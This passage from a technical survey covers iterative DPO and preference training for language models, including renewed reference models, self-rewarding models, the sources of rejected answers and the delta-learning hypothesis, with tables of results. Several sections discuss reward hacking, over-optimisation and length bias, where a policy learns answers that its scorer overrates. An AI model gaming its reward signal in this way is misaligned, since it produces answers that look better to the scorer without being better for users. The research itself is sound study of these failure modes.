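Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with reward $r$, and that training reaches its optimum in every round. If the supervised model $\pi_0$ remains the reference, the target is $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, whichever model supplied the answers. A second round then helps only to the extent that the first fell short. If the reference changes each time, every round multiplies the previous policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $T$ rounds

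$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same target as one round at about $\beta = 0.033$. Any error in $r$ is also multiplied by $T$.

The three-answer example shows the same effect with hard labels. The table gives the target probability of the best answer, A. Here $\beta = 1$, the best-against-worst pairs come from separate batches of two, and the second round uses only new pairs.

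| Reward model's ranking | Reference in round 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supervised model | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Correct | Round 1 model | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| B wrongly above A | Supervised model | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B wrongly above A | Round 1 model | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Renewing the reference moves the policy faster towards whatever the reward model ranks highest, even when that ranking is wrong. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) objects that if noisy labels bias the policy in one round, that policy becomes the next reference and carries the bias forward. This can make performance oscillate and worsen over-optimisation, where the policy exploits errors in the preference signal.

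Zhang, Wang and colleagues take the opposite view in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, associating reward hacking with a *static* reference. The formula above supports *TPMM-DPO* on this point, though a developer who renews the reference can compensate by raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier.

### From the first experiments to a standard recipe

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "iterative DPO" in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They first trained a Llama-7B model, already fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, on 10,000 pairs that people had labelled. This model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best and worst as a new pair. For the second round, they went back to the supervised model and trained it on both sets of pairs.

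The second round raised DPO's win rate against OpenAI's older Davinci-003 model from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs. It also raised the win rate of models trained with the paper's own loss, pairwise cringe, from 52.0% to 54.7%. That loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and, at each position in the rejected one, favours another likely token over the one that appears there. It switches off once the chosen answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. Since results improved with both losses, the benefit doesn't depend on the details of DPO. But the second round also had three times as many pairs, so fresh samples may not account for all of the improvement.

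*RLHF Workflow* found a larger difference between three rounds of iterative DPO and ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5 | 8.17 | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 80.7 | 60.4 |

The gain over ordinary DPO is almost entirely in conversation. The two runs differ in both the number of rounds and the source of the answers, so the effect of repetition can't be separated from that of using the model's own samples.

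For problems with a known answer, a program can replace the reward model. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, labels responses by checking their final answers. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, this use of iterative DPO improved chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This check doesn't reward length or style, but it accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

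Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), also from 2024, is easy to confuse with SPIN because both describe a model playing against itself. SPPO, however, uses a scoring model rather than demonstrations to label which of the policy's answers wins.

### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also used the policy to score its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy then graded every answer three times, giving one point for each of five criteria, and the average became the score. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discarded ties, which left 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

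| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length, relative to the first row | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.94 | 1.00 | 78.7 | 60.27 | 35.48 |
| After one round | 15.38 | 1.42 | 80.4 | 59.29 | 33.07 |
| After two rounds | 20.44 | 2.34 | 81.7 | 57.70 | 31.86 |

The win rate doubled, but it was not corrected for length, and the answers became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the increase. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, they also preferred the later models' answers, though people can favour longer answers too. Scores on GSM8K and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell in both rounds.

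The fourth column shows how often the model put two answers in the same order as people did. This agreement improved without any new grading examples, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following in general made the model a better judge. However, people wrote the answers in this test, so the test doesn't show how well the model ranks four of its own answers, which are likely to be closer in quality.

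A small model may not be able to grade answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Mistral-7B in *Just Say What You Want*, and more than 80% of the answers received 4 out of 5, which leaves few usable pairs. Their alternative needs no judge. They prompt the model for an answer that deserves 10 out of 10, which becomes the chosen response, and for an answer that deserves a lower score, which becomes the rejected one. The lower score rises from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so that the pairs stay difficult as the model improves.

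This method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%, starting from models that had already undergone preference training. It depends on the model writing worse answers when asked to. The last step is also questionable, because Xiao and colleagues found that training on pairs of answers nearly equal in quality worked poorly.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly on mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

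*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the answer's log-probability under the current policy, which also serves as the reference. Substituting $r = \log \pi_t$ into the usual solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\beta} = \pi_t(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the three-answer example, the mediocre answer B starts as the most probable, at 0.5. Its probability rises to 0.66 after one round and 0.87 after two, while that of A, the best answer, falls from 0.20 to 0.11 and then 0.02. This form of self-reward makes the model's most probable answer even more probable, so it improves the answers only where that answer is also a good one.

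### Whether the pairs keep their contrast

SPIN pairs each demonstration with a response from the model, so the two become more alike as the model approaches the demonstrators' quality. Pairs labelled by score compare the model's own responses with each other, so demonstrations don't limit how good the model can become.

Suppose the scores $r$ of a model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Reweighting the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the mean score by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The scores in the next batch would vary just as much, so in principle the process could continue indefinitely.

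Over several rounds, scores can eventually stop distinguishing between the policy's answers. On a five-point scale, answers start to tie once most of them receive full marks. When a program checks the answers, a prompt yields no pair if every sample is correct or every sample is wrong. Even before that point, a rising score doesn't guarantee better answers, since the policy may be learning to produce answers that the scorer overrates.

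### Measurements of drift

A bias toward longer answers is the easiest such error to measure. *RLHF Workflow* sampled answers to 2,000 prompts and computed the correlation between score and length within each prompt. The average was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, and 0.06 for the paper's own reward model.

Even a weak correlation between score and length matters when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If scores and lengths are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the highest scorer of eight answers is on average $2.85\rho$ standard deviations longer than the lowest, because the expected gap between their scores is 2.85 standard deviations. That is 0.54 standard deviations for UltraRM-13B and 0.17 for the other model. The next round starts from a policy that already writes longer answers and favors length again. The developers saw a significant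 length bias in early experiments with iterative training. They kept a reward model that scores single answers partly because a length penalty is easy to subtract from its scores.

Drift can occur without a reward model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait in a small seed dataset grows when DPO is run in cycles. The seed data supplied the first chosen answers, and the initial model supplied the rejected ones. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the traits held steady or grew from cycle to cycle in most settings, and some runs ended in an extreme form of it. Sentences became much shorter, so repeated DPO doesn't inherently favour length. The traits it amplifies depend on how the chosen and rejected answers differ.

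Evidence on variety is thinner and mixed. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained models to shorten formal proofs and compared the result of a single attempt with the best of 32. Reinforcement learning improved the single attempt but raised the best of 32 only slightly, which suggests that the model's attempts had become more alike. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts, did better than reinforcement learning on the best of 32. The reinforcement learning used GRPO rather than DPO, but both methods favour answers that score above others to the same prompt. In the DPO experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by contrast, the answers became less predictable and didn't settle into one form.

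### Why new samples help when the reward model has no new data

Developers often fit the reward model to the same human comparisons they could use directly for DPO. The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than those comparisons do, and the policy's samples add none. It is therefore unclear why sampling and scoring new answers should work better than training on the original pairs.

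*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that under ideal conditions it shouldn't. Leaving the reference model aside, the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_r \propto e^{r}$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\log \pi_r(a) - \log \pi_r(b) = r(a) - r(b)$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy and the reward model then assign the same probability to every human comparison. If each available reward function corresponds to an available policy and vice versa, the reward model that best fits the comparisons leads to the policy that best fits them, which direct training would also find. With a reference model, this result also requires that the best policies be among those the network can represent.

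The experiments contradict this prediction. They used Pythia models and Reddit summaries, with the same supervised checkpoint, human comparisons, loss and hyperparameters throughout. For the new pairs, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons selected the best and worst. The paper calls this online DPO, but all the sampling happens before training, as in one round of iterative DPO. The figures show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

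| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, for two epochs | 52.2 | – |
| DPO on new pairs, from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on new pairs, from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions, so the reward model captures the preferences better than a policy trained directly on the comparisons would. Training the policy on the reward model's rankings then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

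If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests support this. For two-word summaries, new pairs raised the DPO model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw, so judging accurately would require knowing the reference text. New pairs changed that score from 0.354 to 0.352.

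These tests don't rule out other explanations. With two-word answers, the original comparisons may already cover most of what the model could write. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries and may have been inaccurate. The paper reports further experiments against five rival explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, but acknowledges that they don't conclusively exclude them.

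*RLHF Workflow* emphasises coverage instead. In its theoretical algorithm, one policy makes the best use of the data so far and another explores answers whose reward is still uncertain. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features that determine the reward. New preference labels improve the reward estimate in every round of this algorithm, but the practical recipe keeps one reward model throughout. New samples can therefore train the policy on that model's rankings of unfamiliar answers, but they can't correct the reward model's mistakes.

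Lambert also mentions that DPO on a fixed dataset may raise the probability of answers that appear nowhere in the data. New samples would bring such answers into the next round, where the scorer can reject them.

### Rounds without a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither demonstrations nor scores. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, and the model being trained answers the question with and without the hint. The answer written with the hint becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected response. DPO then trains the model to give the better answer without the hint, and the reference model is updated each round.

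The proposer's reward measures how much less probable the hint makes the unaided answer $a$, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid q) - \log \pi(a \mid q, h)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the question and $h$ the hint. A large $\delta$ should mean that the question is hard and the hint informative, but it may also mean that the hint gives the solution away. Huang and colleagues therefore train the proposer to increase $\delta$, then keep only the half of the pairs with the lower values. The choice made little difference. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score after one round was 34.96 with this filter, 34.65 with no filter and 34.04 with the upper half.

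| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Average of seven scores | 33.95 | 34.96 | 35.43 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Length-controlled win rate | 8.94 | 9.07 | 8.47 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 7.19 | 11.36 | 12.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of seven scores | 42.77 | 43.08 | 43.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 24.12 | 23.88 | 27.86 |
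| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.63 |

The averages rose by only 1.1 to 1.5 points in two rounds, and while some individual measures rose, others fell. Still, the method shows that a target that changes between rounds can replace fixed demonstrations. Apart from the filter and a correction for length, the formula for source-labelled pairs applies, with the hinted model in place of the demonstrators. At $\beta = 1$ the target is the distribution of hinted answers, which can improve from round to round. Progress would stop once hints no longer improve the answers, even if they still change them.

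### The cost of each round, and current use

Every round requires new answers to every prompt, and most of those answers never enter a pair. Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation by grouping similar prompts and choosing mainly from the groups where the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. With Llama-3-8B and three rounds, using 30% of the prompts in each round cut total computation from 19.8 to 6.0 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). The average score over nine tests was 42.8, compared with 42.4 when using all the prompts and 39.3 when using a random 30%.

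The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. It treats the log-ratio of the two probabilities as a measure of the gradient's size, but the gradient depends on how quickly that ratio changes with the model's parameters, not on its value. The rule may also encourage longer answers. A long answer usually has a low total log-probability, so pairs with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one rank highly.

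More specialised systems now also use iterative DPO. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain features found inside other language models, using two rounds of DPO, the second with new pairs and an updated reference model. For general preference training, Lambert judges that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning but remain in wide use because they are simple and make it quick to test changes to the data. He expects the gap to persist as developers improve their reinforcement learning systems for reasoning models.

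## Whether the rejected response should come from the current model

SPIN and iterative DPO both take the rejected answer from a recent copy of the policy. Answers from other models are often better or more varied, and large collections of them already exist. Neither source has consistently given better results in experiments. Most of these experiments replace the chosen answers along with the rejected ones, so the effect of the rejected answers is hard to isolate.

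### Measuring distribution shift

Distribution shift here means the gap between the answers in the preference pairs and the answers the policy now gives. The probability of a whole answer is a poor measure of it. If a model gives every token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about $3\times10^{-47}$, although the model could easily have written it. The average log-probability per token removes the effect of length:

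$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p_t$ is the policy's probability for the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The average is −0.36 for this answer. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of minus this average, which is 1.43 here. The model is less likely to write text with a higher perplexity.

Perplexity still depends on the prompt. The opening of a story has many plausible next words, so even the model's own samples contain improbable tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, correct for this with a consistency weight, which they take from an earlier method called WPO:

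$$w=\left(\frac{p_1}{s_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{s_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{s_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $s_t$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at position $t$. This sum equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model itself. If the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.46, and dividing each probability by this sum gives ratios of 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. A long answer sampled from such distributions at a temperature of 1 has a weight of about 0.89. Sampling at a lower temperature picks the most likely token more often and can push the weight above 1.

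For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues measured an average weight of 1.01 on the model's own answers and 0.60 on answers from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the averages were 0.91 and 0.54. The weight measures only how typical the text is of the model, so a fluent but false answer can get as high a weight as a good one.

### The case for the model's own mistakes

A rejected answer sampled from the policy contains some of the policy's own faults. In the Southampton example, the supervised model invents percentages, so rejecting its answer discourages a fault it has. Rejecting a fault the model never makes corrects little, although lowering the probability of unlikely answers can have side effects.

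Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Their experiments and theoretical analysis generally favoured methods that sample from the policy, according to *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025).

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument that applies to any use of DPO, although the paper is about models that answer questions about images. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability close to zero, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that answer becomes very large, and so does its implicit reward. The weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c))$, then falls to zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

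This argument concerns only the chosen answer. By the same reasoning, a *rejected* answer with a reference probability close to zero would have a very large implicit reward, which would bring the weight close to 1. Off-policy rejected answers would then get the strongest gradient.

The argument also fails for the chosen answer, because it holds the policy's probability fixed while the reference model's falls. The two models start out identical, so the weight begins at 1/2 no matter how improbable the answer is. It reaches zero only after the policy has learned to separate the two answers.

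Zhang and colleagues also correctly point out that a policy can't give any probability to an answer that the reference model rules out completely, since the KL penalty would be infinite. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so this case doesn't arise. But the target policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a chosen answer that the reference model hardly ever writes still needs a very large ratio $p_c/p_r$ to become common. This is again a reason to prefer familiar *chosen* answers.

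Their own pairs show that "written by the model" can be too loose a definition of on-policy. The model writes the chosen answer after seeing the image and an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and the rejected answer after seeing the image with that region partly erased. It might not make the rejected answer's mistake if it saw the original image.

Answers sampled from the current model also need reliable labels. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* describes two runs that trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on its own answers. Selecting pairs by outcome alone lowered the average score on three visual tests from 81.14 to 75.82, while selecting them with a separate checklist for each question raised it to 82.69.

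### Whether the better source changes during training

Sun and colleagues used two rounds of DPO to compare stored answers from UltraFeedback with the models' own answers to the same prompts. PairRM labelled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the supervised Zephyr model and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters).

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
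|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Stored answers | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own answers | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Stored, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then stored | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers than from stored ones, while Phi-2 always did better with stored answers. Zephyr did best with stored answers in the first round and its own in the second, scoring 14 points higher than when it used its own answers in both rounds.

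Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and learns most from varied answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality answers.

To separate the effect of variety from the effect of which model wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the UltraFeedback pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 12.65 points, Llama-3's pairs by 5.41 and Zephyr's own by 5.58. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round raised the win rate by 3.00 points with UltraFeedback pairs, 8.55 with Llama-3's and 12.51 with Zephyr's own.

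The second-round figures are the clearest evidence in this study for on-policy data. By then Zephyr's win rate was 20.77, slightly below Llama-3's 24.59, so its answers were probably no better than Llama-3's. Training on them still improved Zephyr by four points more than training on Llama-3's did. However, both the chosen and the rejected answers changed, so the rejected ones alone may not explain the advantage.

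Variety is a less certain explanation for the first round. Wang and colleagues trained a close relative of the supervised Zephyr model on pairs written entirely by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and this also clearly worked better than training on the model's own answers. This suggests that a weak model can gain from much better answers even if they all come from one strong model and are not especially varied.

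### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues also propose a test that a developer can run before each round:

1. For each prompt, take two answers from the current model and two from the stored dataset.
2. Let the preference model compare each of the model's answers with each stored answer, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins for each source over all prompts.
4. Train on the source with more wins.

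The result is a boundary score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the model should train on its own answers. The paper's formula gives the share of wins for the stored answers, but its algorithm and results fit only the share of wins for the model's own answers. Llama-3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 at its three starting points, and Phi-2 scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr's score rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after a round of training on stored answers.

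With two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its score of 0.58 favored using its own answers again, but it gained 8.5 points from stored answers and 5.5 from its own. Some of the correct picks are weak evidence because the two sources gave such similar results, with a gap of just 0.18 points on Phi-2.

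The test was less reliable with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss. After one round of training on stored answers, Llama-3 scored 0.66 on the test, but training on its own answers cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%.

The score is a less reliable guide to a model's stage of training than its name suggests. It measures whether the judge prefers the model's answers to one set of stored answers, so the same model can fall on either side of the boundary if the dataset or judge changes, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't measure how varied the answers are. Llama-3's answers would have looked like better first-round data for Zephyr than UltraFeedback's if judged on quality alone, but they produced less than half the gain.

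### Mixing the two sources

A developer can use both sources in the same round. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) combined equal numbers of on-policy and stored pairs, keeping the total the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised version of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The same reward model scored the answers from both sources. The table gives length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 prompts.

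| Pairs | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Stored only | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| Own only | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| Equal mixture | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

The two sources gave nearly equal results when used alone, and mixing them did better in all four cases. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points matches the average for Tülu 3 only. The same calculation for Llama-3.1 gives 3.0 points.

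Li and Khashabi suggest that the sources help with different tasks. On Llama-3.1, on-policy pairs led by 5.72 points on mathematics prompts and 7.02 on coding, but trailed by 2.85 on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. Each category contains only some of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. If the standard deviation is about 1.4 points on the full set, it would be about 4 on a category of 100 prompts, so the differences on open-ended tasks could easily be noise.

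Pan and colleagues added a smaller share of on-policy data to UltraFeedback pairs. They describe the added responses as rejected ones, so the chosen responses probably stayed similar, which makes this a more direct test than most. They ran the test with chosen responses that a reward model scored as good and with ones it scored as poor.

| Chosen answers | On-policy share | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
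|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Replacing 10% of the data with on-policy data raised the win rate by 4.9 points when the chosen answers were good and by 1.9 points when they were poor. Doubling the share brought no further gain. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen answers but can't make up for bad ones. When the chosen answers are poor, some of the model's own answers may also be better than the chosen ones.

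### Combining two models in one answer

Wang and colleagues use two models to write each answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model in training continues at a temperature of 0.6. The reward model ArmoRM scores five such answers per prompt, and the best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. Both responses are therefore on-policy except for their first few tokens.

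A few tokens can decide what kind of answer follows. In one example, the prompt asks for a specific event. The model refuses when it writes the whole answer itself, but when a stronger model supplies the words "A few years ago", the first model describes an event in detail. The reward model scores the second answer higher, though the detail is no evidence that the event took place.

The table compares four ways of producing the answers for Gemma-2-9B-it. In the third, Gemma rewrites a complete answer from Qwen in its own words.

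| Source of the answers | Average reward | Consistency weight | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's first tokens, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

Qwen's original answers and Gemma's rewrites of them have the same average reward, but the rewrites are more typical of Gemma and produce a better model when used for training. Gemma's own answers and the continued ones are about equally typical of Gemma, and the set with the higher reward produces the better model. Both quality and distribution shift therefore seem to matter, although the chosen answers may account for most of both effects.

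On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 46.9 with Qwen's answers, 48.1 with the model's own and 50.6 with continued ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their method but took the on-policy settings from earlier work. The drop from using another model's answers also varies widely. Gemma reached 57.2 when trained with Athene-70B's answers, 11 points below training with its own.

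### Pairs from two other models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested preference pairs written entirely by other models and labelled without any scoring. For each prompt, they chose the answer from one small model and rejected the answer from an even smaller model of the same family. Such pairs should work badly if rejected answers have to come from the current model. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it can already write.

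The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. For comparison, they used the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o ranked answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Average of the chosen model | Average of Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 57.2 (before DPO) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
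| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 11.4 points below the model in training, but using its answers as the chosen responses still helped. The labels were also fairly accurate. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of the pairs from the best combination, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

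A smaller experiment shows how a model can go beyond its training data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues used pairs in which the chosen answer had three such sections and the rejected one had two. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model learned from the pairs that more sections are better, but none of them included an answer with too many.

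To explain why weak pairs can help, Geng and colleagues analyse a logistic regression model, a simple classifier defined by a vector of parameters. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal vector, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the vectors of the models that produce the chosen and rejected labels. If all three have length 1 and $\alpha$ denotes each one's cosine similarity with the ideal, then

$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

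The difference between the two models points towards the ideal whenever the chosen model is more accurate, even if both are poor. The difference also contains both models' errors. In high dimensions, these errors are nearly at right angles to those of the model being trained, so they do little harm at first. But they accumulate, so training has to stop before they outweigh the benefit.

Geng and colleagues also tested pairs in which only one response was on-policy. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. When the pairs were reversed, so that its own answers were rejected, the average fell to 63.2. The changes are small, but using an on-policy rejected answer evidently doesn't help by itself if the chosen answer is usually worse.

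### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen response and the smaller model's as the rejected one. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu 3's results improved as the difference between the paired models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

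Training the model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen over those from the 32-billion or the 14-billion version made it worse than before. The probabilities of both answers in each pair fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. Label noise may also have contributed, because the smaller of two strong models will often write the better answer. When Wang and colleagues used only answers from the same 72-billion-parameter model but had a reward model label each pair, the weakly trained Mistral model improved.

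In the Qwen 3 pairs used for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the larger model is more than 50 times the size of the smaller one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers found that these pairs and pairs labelled by a judge model provide complementary signals.

### What models learn from such pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that, in reasoning tasks, correctness explains little of the benefit of pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's. They trained Nemotron-8B on Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, using all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers.

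| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average on science and other out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

On mathematics, all four versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, compared with about 71.1% before training. Even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped slightly. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns from the quality of the reasoning. But the gain with reversed labels could also come from training on this kind of text, regardless of which response is preferred. A run with randomly assigned labels would test this.

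The evidence for selecting pairs is stronger. A judge model rated the solutions on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most on this quality matched or beat training on all 16,500. The rejected answers came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model. When Lee and colleagues kept these and replaced the chosen answers with those of stronger models, scores improved steadily in science and coding but hardly changed in mathematics.

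### Where fixed pairs of models fail

Curci and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. They started with a preference dataset whose answers came from many models and whose labels came from a judge model. To build each new dataset, they kept the prompts but replaced every pair of answers with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model, using the same two models throughout. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training it on the new datasets lowered that score by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

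They attribute the failure to features that identify the author without making the answer better. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Guessing which answer is the chosen one from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

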